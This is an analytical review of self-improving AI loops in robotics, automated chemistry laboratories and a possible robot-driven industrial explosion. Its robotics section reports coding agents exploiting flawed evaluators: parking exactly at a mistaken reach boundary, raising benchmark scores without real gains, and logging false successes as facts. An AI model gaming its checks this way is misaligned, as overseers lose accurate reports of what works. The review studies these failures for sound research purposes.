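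The weak first step also makes the gain hard to detect, so a repair can look worthless until someone fixes an earlier step. In 20 rollouts, the robot reaches step 10 about three times. The old version would pass step 10 on all three attempts 73% of the time, so tests that start from the beginning of the task can barely distinguish the two versions. If someone raised the first step to 90%, the same repair to step 10 would add 2.1 points, and the robot would reach that step in nearly 8 rollouts out of 20.

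Most failures occur at the first weak step, so most of the evidence and repairs end up there too. Wang calls this "frontier lock". From round 66 on, 57% of fridge rollouts failed at the first step and fewer than 1% passed five steps. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which every task needs first. In round 118 the agents produced a grasp that beat the old one on unseen scenes, and the advantage held when the simulator repeated the comparison. But none of the next 60 rollouts succeeded at any task. In three of the four fridge scenes the robot chose the wrong shelf every time, so a better grasp could not help it succeed there.

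The formula for a gain assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the others, which isn't always true. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of coding agents that control physical machines, gives an example from a system called DynaHarness. One revision took a routine for putting things into a microwave and extended it to every appliance and fitting in the kitchen. The revision passed its side-by-side test, but in the next full evaluation, tasks that involved placing an object on a stove had 79 fewer successes. Those successes came back once the researchers undid the revision.

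### Three conditions for a change to help

Wang argues that an accepted change improves the whole task only if three conditions hold: the evidence must describe the failure correctly, a fix must be possible within what the agent is allowed to change, and the test must be able to detect the improvement. None of these concerns how well the agent writes code. All three are usually easy to meet in software, because a failing test points to the cause of the failure and the fix is in the code.

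An accurate description of a failure can still mislead, as the grasp shows. The arm sometimes stopped short of an object, so the gripper closed on air and the evaluator reported "no grasp contact". The agent then tried to improve the grasp, although the problem was the arm's motion or where the robot had parked two steps earlier. Wang suggests that an evaluator should check whether a step could have succeeded from where it began and, if not, assign the failure to the earlier step that made success impossible.

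Wang uses the phrase "the top shelf" to illustrate the limits on what an agent may change. One of the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was on top. Another accepted the whole phrase but marked a vague area covering several shelves. The agent tried to identify the top shelf with geometric rules, and the skill for finding regions grew to 3,056 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. Over 27 attempts, the rules always fixed the problem in one of two recorded scenes and never in the other. Yet Qwen2.5-VL, a small open vision-language model, identified the shelf correctly in all four recorded camera views on which Wang tried it. The coding agent was a large vision-language model and had received images of the failed attempts, so it could probably have picked out the shelf too, but it could influence the robot only through code.

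This case fits the condition less well than Wang suggests, because the agent was allowed to request new models. For most of the run it asked for repairs to its existing vision model, and it turned to vision-language models only after a person suggested them. The test apparatus made this worse by treating many research requests as code changes and recording them as failures. In later rounds the agent read this history, assumed the request was already on file, and moved on. When vision-language models were added, the installing agent registered them in a category that the robot's skills never called. The robot never used 12 of the 20 outside models registered during the run. A more capable agent might have asked for the right kind of model sooner, or noticed that nothing was calling it.

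The replay test failed the remaining condition. It required a change to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures, but most problems had only one or two recordings, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected. In all, the tests rejected 119 changes that had fixed at least one recorded failure. The tests were also too lenient. Where the old version already succeeded on every fresh scene, the required improvement was zero, and 22 changes passed without beating the old version in any comparison. Chance also played a large part. When the simulator repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, only 19 gave the same result.

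More rollouts would help with that last problem. Li and colleagues cite an experiment outside robotics in which one agent revised the software around another and kept only the versions that beat their predecessors. Success on unseen cases rose from 51% to 67% with 100 rollouts per round, but fell to 47% with five. On a robot arm, 100 rollouts per round could take days.

### Parking on the edge of a sphere

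Before the robot can pick something up, it has to park within reach. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm in any direction. An arm's actual reach also depends on its joints, the height of the object and any obstacles. The agent's approach skill learned to park the robot right at the 0.85-metre limit. The logs contain 276 approaches counted as successes at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, but the grasps that followed failed because the arm couldn't reach the object.

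Wang doesn't regard this as cheating, and that seems fair. The agent satisfied its definition of "reachable", and it was working from a poor description of the robot. The robot can raise its torso, which would have brought the top shelf within reach, but the list of available actions left this out. The agent reported missing information on the actuators 34 times. The description also understated the speed of the wheeled base by a factor of more than 20.

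Wang argues that a stronger agent would find such errors faster. The loop keeps whatever scores well, and wherever the evaluator is wrong, there may be an easier way to score than doing the task. Driving to the edge of a sphere is easier than finding a spot from which an arm can get past a fridge door. A weak agent might try a few parking positions and never discover that the edge scores well. An agent that tries more variations, and chooses them better, will reach the edge sooner, and the evaluator will score each step towards it as an improvement.

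There is some evidence that loops drift towards the errors in their evaluators. A study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at Weco, included in *SpecBench* (2026), measured how often agents that optimise code raise their score without improving performance on the real task. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on a benchmark of code for graphics chips, and in 46.8% on another benchmark. In CriticHack, a robot experiment described by Li and colleagues, a policy trained against a learned evaluator. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but how often the robot handled the wrong object also rose, by 10.9 points. When the policy trained on the simulator's own record of success, wrong-object failures didn't increase significantly.

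An agent that builds its own evaluator can do even worse. *SEAR* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents practise simulated robot tasks. Li and colleagues describe one run in which an agent calibrated a success check on 16 episodes. The check then recorded 699 successes, 91% of which were false. The agent saved the false successes in its memory as facts. The run's final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

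None of these results compares weaker agents with stronger ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) comes closer, and its result points the other way. It followed a series of agents, each an improved version of the last, and found that later ones exploited faulty scoring less often on 38 test cases of a kind not used to select them. The experiments couldn't show which revisions had caused the decline. An agent less inclined to game a score could still have parked on Wang's sphere, because it had no indication that the sphere was wrong. But a stronger agent might also be quicker to spot a bad definition. In Singapore, several faults in the test apparatus came to light because the agent declined to make a change and explained why. Greater ability could therefore help agents both exploit errors and discover them sooner, and much depends on whether anyone acts on the agent's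 objections. A wrong definition wastes rounds in a simulator, but on hardware a wrongly specified goal can also do harm.

Wang would also let agents propose repairs to the test apparatus, and would check each proposal by seeing which past decisions it would reverse. But *Who Improves the Robot?* argues that an evaluator outside the system has to judge changes to the verifier, because a verifier that judges changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without getting better. The two ideas are compatible, but somebody still has to build and maintain the outside evaluator, which is the same sort of work as the 113 repairs that people made.

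### How far one run can be trusted

The study has one author, who built the system, set its rules, diagnosed its failures and counted the repairs. It covers a single run in one simulated kitchen. The 486 failed rollouts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the fridge task reused the same four starting scenes. The fridge and cabinet results did not change from round 90 to round 102. Rollouts in a real kitchen would have varied more, but each would have been slower and riskier.

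Wang acknowledges most of this, and says he can't tell whether a different agent or more computing power would have solved the task. That makes it hard to accept his stronger claim, that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. He changed the language model once and its reasoning effort twice, while also repairing the test apparatus, and he never ran the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort. The particular faults are much better established because the logs document them. For example, a single run is enough to show that 276 parking positions lay within a millimetre of a wrong boundary.

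*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents, which Wang's study did not do. It kept the robot tools, scenes and procedure the same and changed only the language model that wrote the control programs. On one set of simulated tasks, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 56%. In one task, the robot had to get a book under a shelf that was too low for its hand to fit while holding the book upright. Opus 4.6's program carried the book above the cabinet and stalled. Opus 5.5's program knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of trials. So the agent can matter a great deal when the test apparatus is well built. Wang may still be right about his own system, because even a better agent can't make much use of inaccurate evidence about the failure.

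### Why other systems kept improving

Other loops did accumulate gains, some of them in RoboCasa365, a larger successor to Wang's simulator. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedRSI*, report 77.0% success overall, and 71.3% on multi-step tasks that the robot's underlying policy had never trained on. The best earlier system in their comparison reached 40.1% on those tasks. *InteractVLA* (2026) reports 84.8% on the same category, after its agent had practised such tasks in other layouts. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), success on 22 tasks rose from 28.6% after the first round of practice to 95.0% after the fifteenth. RoboEvo² also improved over eight rounds in simulation.

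Shorter tasks explain part of the difference. Many robot benchmarks use tasks of only one or two movements, so the product formula lowers their success rates much less. In Song and colleagues' comparison, π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, completed 39.6% of single-skill tasks but 1.2% of the unfamiliar multi-step ones. At 39.6% per step, five steps in a row would succeed about 1% of the time. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues' system handled most of the multi-step tasks in RoboCasa365, which chain between two and fifteen subtasks, according to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026). An average can still hide individual tasks that never succeed.

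Their robot also started from a stronger position because it already had a trained policy, and the agents improved the code and skills around it. Wang's robot had no trained policy and depended on code that linked separate models for seeing, grasping and planning. If most steps already work reasonably well, rollouts reach the later steps, and the loop can learn from them.

Recovering from mistakes helps in the same way. Suppose the robot in the 15-step example could notice every failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success. The success rate would rise to 64% for the first step and 99% for each of the others, raising task success from 9% to about 56%. In practice, a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, and Wang's robot would have picked the wrong shelf again. To correct the mistake, it needed to move and take another look, but the agent writing the control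 program never learned to add that step.

Automatic resets like ENPIRE's, which can start each attempt just before the hardest step, deal more directly with frontier lock. Wang recommends the same approach, though he didn't try it. But the reset routine also determines which situations the robot practises in, and *SEAR* found that a run of successes in practice doesn't guarantee success in scenes that someone else sets up.

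Better verification probably made the largest difference, or at least has the best evidence. ASPIRE records what the robot saw and did at every call to a vision, planning or movement tool, so the agent can find the call that went wrong. Adding this record, along with the means to re-run repairs, raised average success from 14% to 62%. A separate agent also must reproduce a repair before it is added to the shared library. Li and colleagues report that removing the acceptance test from another system, RoboBridge, lowered success from 83% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. Song and colleagues test a code change and a skill change separately and together from the same starting states, which shows whether both still help when combined.

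These systems only partly avoid the problem. As ASPIRE's library grew from 50 source tasks to 90, average success on new long tasks rose, but success at turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it fell from 68% to 26%. Lu and colleagues note that the system never re-checks library entries after adding them, so some may become misleading. When ASPIRE learned to solve a Rubik's Cube on a real robot, people still reset the scene between episodes.

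Nobody has yet run Wang's loop with only one of these differences changed, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. He proposes an experiment that would settle part of this by testing changes to later steps that researchers already know to be good. Each change would be tested once from the start of the task and once from scenes reset to the step in question, to compare how many each method detects. Going by the arithmetic of the 15-step example, the second method should detect many more. Even so, the robot might not get the mustard into the fridge, because it would still have to find the top shelf.

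## Laboratories that choose, run and learn from their own experiments

A chemistry laboratory suits a self-improving system better than a kitchen does. Many experiments have only a few steps. Each experiment starts with clean containers and fresh ingredients, and an instrument measures the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, counts laboratories among the clearest demonstrations of language models affecting the physical world, partly for these reasons. It also warns that the successes come from limited set-ups and don't amount to a general scientist that works unattended.

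After a self-driving laboratory chooses an experiment, it has to turn that choice into instructions for machines, which mix, heat or incubate the ingredients and measure the result so that the laboratory can learn from it. According to *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), chemists ran simple loops of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s to tune reactions and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures). Language models have since made it easier to instruct the machines and draw on published research, but the machines still have to dispense the right amount of liquid.

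### Choosing the next experiment

A laboratory can run only a small fraction of the possible experiments, so what it learns depends heavily on which ones it picks. Suppose it is looking for the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction. It has run several trials near 80 °C, where its model predicts a yield of 70%, give or take 2 points. It has run none near 140 °C, where the model predicts 60%, give or take 15. If the laboratory always ran the experiment with the highest predicted yield, it would stay near 80 °C and never find out whether 140 °C is better.

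Bayesian optimisation, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists among the common methods, handles this by giving uncertain options some credit. One simple version scores each candidate as

score = predicted yield + κ × uncertainty

where κ is a number that people choose. With κ = 1, the score is 72 for 80 °C and 75 for 140 °C, so the laboratory tries the hotter reaction. If the yield turns out to be 52%, the model lowers its prediction for that region and becomes more certain of it, and the laboratory goes back to 80 °C. If the yield is 74%, it has found a better region to explore. A laboratory with only a few experiments left would set κ low, because it has little time to use what it learns.

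Sometimes the most useful experiment is one that nobody expects to give a good yield. One explanation of the data may predict that heat destroys the catalyst, while another predicts that heat speeds it up. A very hot trial would distinguish the two, but the laboratory would learn almost nothing from a lukewarm trial for which both predict a 65% yield. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) formalizes this by having the laboratory assign a probability P(ω | D) to each possible explanation ω, given the data D so far, and revise these probabilities after every result. Because each measurement contains some random error, the laboratory has to use some of its trials to repeat earlier ones.

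### Protein mixtures designed by GPT-5

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 in a loop with Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, which users operate remotely through software (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, by combining a DNA template with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. Their test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield by its brightness.

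GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Software rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out. The robots filled the wells, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote laboratory notes and designed the next batch.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested almost 30,000 different mixtures. The cheapest one made protein at $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. The new mixture also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

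People contributed a good deal to this result. Between the third and fourth rounds, Ginkgo staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA template. The team also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and Olsen's paper. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but because all these changes were made at once, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

A litre of the cheapest mixture costs about $1,280, against $1,676 for Olsen's. Most of that saving must come from the lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, because the new workflow put smaller, fixed amounts of both into every mixture. GPT-5's contribution was to find combinations of the other ingredients that produced more protein anyway. It also deserves some credit for ideas, since it suggested several of the cheap ingredients in Olsen's recipe before it had seen the paper.

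Measurement error was a problem from the start. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture sometimes varied by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 criticised this in its notes, and Ginkgo staff reformulated several stock solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation then fell to 17%. Even so, a mixture that Smith and colleagues highlight for nearly tripling the yield in small wells gave 0.72 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The best of thousands of noisy results is probably partly due to luck, so retests are more trustworthy than first scores. The team retested its leading mixtures, partly by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tubes.

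GPT-5 made few serious mistakes. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein.

It isn't clear how widely the recipe will work. The main result covers one protein and one production system, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). When the team tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test. Ginkgo said in a press release carried by ManufacturingTomorrow that the findings had not yet been peer reviewed, although the company was already selling the improved mix.

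### Catalysts, crystals and a spoiled batch

Materials laboratories have reported gains from far fewer experiments. Flex-Cat, built by researchers in North Carolina, looks for catalysts that turn simple chemicals into aldehydes, which manufacturers use in plastics and detergents. It prepares a catalyst, runs the reaction under high pressure, analyses the products and chooses the next trial. Technology Networks' *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* reports that Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands, the molecules that tune the catalyst. Some combinations of catalyst and conditions raised activity more than 2.5-fold. The researchers chose the reaction and set a goal for each of three search campaigns.

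PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State and Brown universities, took 12 hours and 120 experiments to make lead-free crystals brighter. The crystals are plates a few billionths of a metre thick that could be useful in light detectors. The platform could work this quickly because the crystals form in small flowing droplets, each acting as a miniature reactor. Scientists chose the ingredients and the property to improve. *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, distinguishes choosing the next experiment from choosing what to research.

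Running many experiments at once can also multiply a single mistake. In autumn 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one used the Gemini 4 Argon model and Molecule.one's system, Maria, to look for a new reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the system planned 384 experiments and chemists adjusted the plan. The reaction failed in almost all of them. The chemists found that nearly every mixture contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither they nor the AI had noticed. One experiment happened to leave out one of the two, and it worked.

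The chemists and the AI planned a second series without it, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final cycle, six of seven single-container reactions gave the required result. Running a few trials first might have revealed the problem with much less waste. A large batch saves time only if its experiments don't all depend on the same wrong assumption.

### The A-Lab and its "new" materials

The best-known dispute over a self-driving laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of materials that computer calculations predict to be stable.

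*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the loop works. Models trained on published research propose up to five recipes for each target. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the product. An instrument scatters X-rays off the powder, producing a pattern of peaks characteristic of its crystals, and software compares this pattern with the one the target should produce. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the laboratory works out which intermediate reactions took place and looks for a recipe that avoids the unhelpful ones.

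This worked well for a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first route produced intermediate substances that had almost no tendency to turn into the target. The laboratory switched to ingredients that formed a different intermediate, and the yield rose by about 70%. But 30 of the 36 successes in the corrected paper came from recipes based on the literature and didn't depend on such learning.

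*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that the laboratory had misidentified what it made. The paper examined all 43 claimed successes, including two that people had helped with, and concluded that none was a new material. It found the automated analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable. It also faulted the predictions, because the database behind them assumed that when a crystal contains two metals, their atoms alternate in a regular arrangement. The atoms can instead be scattered at random over the same positions, and about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably random versions that chemists already knew.

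Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, conceded early on that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. They re-examined the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also dropped another compound because the laboratory's training data had included it by mistake. These changes lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and replaced "novel" in the title with "inorganic".

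The two sides still disagree about some of the chemistry. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the X-ray data support all 36 compounds, and they count a partly random version of a target as a success. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the robots can make what people ask for, but it doesn't answer the objection that chemists already knew many of the random versions, so the claim of dozens of discoveries has not held up.

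The loop was unlikely to find these errors itself. Once the software recorded a target as made, the laboratory stopped working on it, so a false success received less scrutiny than a failure. As with the faulty evaluators in robotics, more experiments of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether any known material could explain the pattern before claiming a new material. Outside chemists did that checking in this case, and the correction took more than two years.

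### When a laboratory improves itself

A laboratory improves itself if its results change something that it will use in later work, such as its model, its instruments or the computers that run the model. Finding a cheaper way to make protein improves the product but may leave the laboratory unchanged.

The model's predictions usually improve during a search, but if the laboratory discards them when it moves on to another reaction, the only lasting improvement is to the product. The A-Lab, by contrast, has kept a record of 88 reactions between pairs of substances, which it can use to predict the results of some untried recipes. This can cut the number of recipes worth testing by up to 80%.

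The protein loop gave GPT-5 results to read but did not retrain it. Smith and colleagues say that a laboratory on this scale produces enough data for reinforcement learning, so someone could use the results to retrain the model. The loop did improve its own measurements with human help, when staff changed the stock solutions because GPT-5 had reported variation. It may also have made its future experiments cheaper. Ingredients and disposable supplies are most of the cost of running such a laboratory, so a cheaper protein mixture lets it run more tests on the same budget.

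Some companies intend to retrain their models on the results of their experiments. Radical AI, a New York company whose chief science officer is Ceder, can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the data go back into the system that predicts which alloys to try. Periodic Labs, which launched in 2025 with $300 million, wants to train stronger AI models on its experiments, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. Its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), says that its laboratories will also supply negative results, which researchers seldom publish. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the investment firm a16z, describes nature as the reinforcement learning environment, in which the model predicts a material's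 properties, robots make the material, and measurements show whether the prediction was right.

These plans come closer to self-improvement than anything in the protein project, but so far they are mostly statements by companies and their investors. The A-Lab dispute also shows that instruments and software can produce wrong experimental results, and a model trained on those results could learn the errors along with the chemistry.

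A laboratory could improve its own computers by finding better materials for chips, and so contribute to the feedback loop in chip production. Periodic Labs says its AI agents are helping a semiconductor manufacturer deal with heat. A company called Discovered Materials tests whether language models can find insulating materials that conduct heat well, which would help manufacturers stack memory directly on top of processors without overheating them. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, the models were much better at finding candidate materials than at working out how to make them. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of four candidates per run by calculation, but the benchmark lists only one of its materials as having a plausible production method. The six other models also found candidates, but none had a plausible production method.

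Even a laboratory that retrains its model isn't necessarily improving recursively. It would also have to pass a version of Luo and colleagues' test for robots. The protein project can't serve as that test because the ingredients, tools and available literature changed along the way.

### What faster experiments could bring

The claimed benefits include new medicines and better energy materials. Many medicines are proteins, and cheaper cell-free synthesis would let researchers test more candidates. At least one drug company already uses the method commercially, to make a cancer treatment that attaches a toxic drug to an antibody. The A-Lab tests battery materials, and Periodic Labs hopes to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could carry power with less loss. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* reports that Argonne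 National Laboratory in Illinois, which uses robots to study energy storage and microelectronics, expects such systems to speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times. Ian Foster, who helps lead that work, compares today's systems to very early computers.

Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab now iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The lab still needs people, though. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots can't always recover, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. The A-Lab's own methods also limited what it could make. People made two of the materials it had failed to make by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures, which were not options available to its search software.

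Biological processes cause delays that no robot can remove. The protein mixtures needed hours to react, however quickly GPT-5 designed them, and experiments on cells and animals often take much longer. A new drug must then go through clinical trials, where doctors must wait to see whether patients recover or suffer harm. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, of which 4 are laboratory work and 8 are trials and approval. Making the laboratory work ten times as fast would shorten the total to 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. Better drug candidates might fail less often in trials, which could matter more than the time saved, but producing a green protein more cheaply is little evidence that this would happen.

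A result may also fail to carry over to a larger scale. The cheapest mixture in the GPT-5 project made about 3 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.3 in small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the wells. A laboratory that searches for recipes in small wells may therefore miss the best one for a factory. This problem resembles the simulation-to-reality gap, although the small-scale experiments are real.

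### Accidents and misuse

Automation keeps people away from hot furnaces and pressurised reactors, but a machine may carry out a mistaken instruction that a chemist would have questioned. GPT-5's unit error spoiled one plate of sugar, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in a laboratory that handles toxic or reactive substances.

The software checked whether the laboratory could run GPT-5's designs, but an experiment that can be run may still be unsafe. Other limits probably did more for safety. GPT-5 could use only ingredients that people had stocked, and Ginkgo staff wrote all the instructions for the machines. The A-Lab has similar limits. It tries to make only materials that shouldn't react with air, and its machines are on an isolated network, with only the control computer connected to the internet.

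At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, a system called AutoLabs turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robot and checks them for errors. A person still reviews the instructions before anything runs. That review seems sensible, since the robot could fully carry out only two of the five test experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. Some of the automatic checks caught wrong amounts of chemicals but also added unnecessary steps.

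Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, because a harmful request may be well formed. Making a dangerous substance takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and a laboratory that takes orders remotely could supply some of that skill. Its operators therefore need to know who their customers are and what an experiment is likely to produce. OpenAI says its protein results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its own safety rules. Chemists have raised the issue too. *PUDA* (2026), a paper on laboratory control software, cites a 2026 article in *Nature Synthesis* entitled *Self-driving laboratories need an autonomy safety harness*.

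Human review of every experiment would be the simplest safeguard, but it doesn't scale well. The GPT-5 project tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, or roughly 200 a day, including work outside the six main rounds. Reviewing each one properly would soon become the slowest step in the laboratory's work. Limits on the ingredients and on what the machines may do with them cover every mixture at once, though someone has to reconsider the limits whenever the model requests a new ingredient, and GPT-5 requested more than 20.

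## Machines that build more machines

People build and supply all the robots and laboratories described so far. An industrial explosion could begin only if machines took over that work, so every estimate of its speed depends on assumptions, some much better supported than others.

Today, people direct production and share the physical work with specialised robots. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been produced. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that the economy has few autonomous robots of any kind and that the machine tools needed to build more are also in short supply.

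### Loops through chips and robots

More and better computer chips can improve AI even if nobody changes the software, because they let developers train larger models and run more copies of them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops in AI development, estimate the delay in each, and judge how likely each is to keep speeding up on its own.

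| Loop | What AI or robots would do | Main delay | Chance of speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve code and training methods | About 3 months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips | Many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Build and run more chip factories | Years | About 80% |

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes much longer. Nvidia's sales of AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Building more chip factories would take even longer, because it involves mining and transporting materials and putting up the buildings.

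Robots that build robots would form a wider feedback loop, since they could also build chip factories, but it would start slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, while Forethought expects that manufacturers would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even from a perfect design.

Davidson and colleagues judge that the slowest feedback loops are the most likely to speed up. A loop speeds up if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a slight improvement in robot design would more than double the output, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Their percentage estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

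Production can also grow without self-improvement. If robots only build copies of themselves, their number compounds, but no copy is better than the last. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production in this way would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has researched self-improving AI for more than three decades, expects machines to both copy and improve themselves. In Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, he predicts that robots able to use human tools and machinery will build more robots and form a "civilization of machines". He calls self-improving hardware "the ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence". He doesn't say how fast such growth would be, but Davidson, Hadshar and Binder try to estimate it.

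### Tenfold output from human workers

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI plans the physical work and people still do it. An AI might watch workers through phones they carry and advise them, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple output. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double the workforce. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. In a forum summary of their note, they say output could rise this much within a few years.

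The estimate assumes that AI can bring average workers and firms up to the level of the best. The factors also overlap, because good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. And doubling the workforce doubles output only if there are enough machines and materials for the extra workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the third part of Binder's series on automated growth, uses a much smaller figure for management. In a typical US industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of its rivals gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could narrow such gaps by only about a third. That would make the second factor about 1.2 rather than 3 and reduce the total to about 5.

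### How quickly robots could double

In the second stage, robots replace human labour entirely. A network of factories would make the parts for machines that make other machines, until the network as a whole could reproduce itself without any single robot having to copy itself.

The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think autonomous factories could initially double the population in about a year, using today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run the machines. They reach this figure in two ways.

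The first compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value added each year

US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, which implies that it would take roughly two years to double its capital. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman managers would make the factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. That assumption is a guess, and the two-year estimate includes all manufacturing, as if a shoe factory could produce machine tools.

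The second way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months. The note gives a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for the cost of a humanoid, which would put the payback time between about six weeks and seven and a half months.

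Davidson and Hadshar recognise that five months is too optimistic, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A robot population that doubled so quickly would need new factories within weeks, but factories take a year or two to build. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that human planning and design make up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. The note's main text gives an estimate of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The one-year figure is probably best read as the fast end of a plausible range.

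### Counting the doublings

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten doublings take 60 years at six years each, or 10 years at one year each.

It could take less time if robots also became cheaper to make. When a robot costs half as much, the same factories can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Suppose this happens after every k doublings, and the first doubling takes T years. The first k doublings then take kT years, the next k take half as long, and so on:

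kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT

In theory, growth becomes unlimited after 2kT years. If T is one year, this happens after 2 years when k = 1 and after 10 years when k = 5. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take.

| First doubling takes | Robots never get cheaper | k = 5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 60 years | 45 years | 12 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 4 years |
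| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar consider k between 1 and 5 likely, based on how quickly costs fell in other industries as production grew. For the economy as a whole, costs halved after about three doublings of production. Computer chips, a famous exception, took only a fifth of a doubling, while some chemical, energy and farm products took as many as ten. The figure for robots is one doubling, but it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the raw data. If robot costs fell as slowly as the slowest of these, production would grow a thousandfold before the first speed-up.

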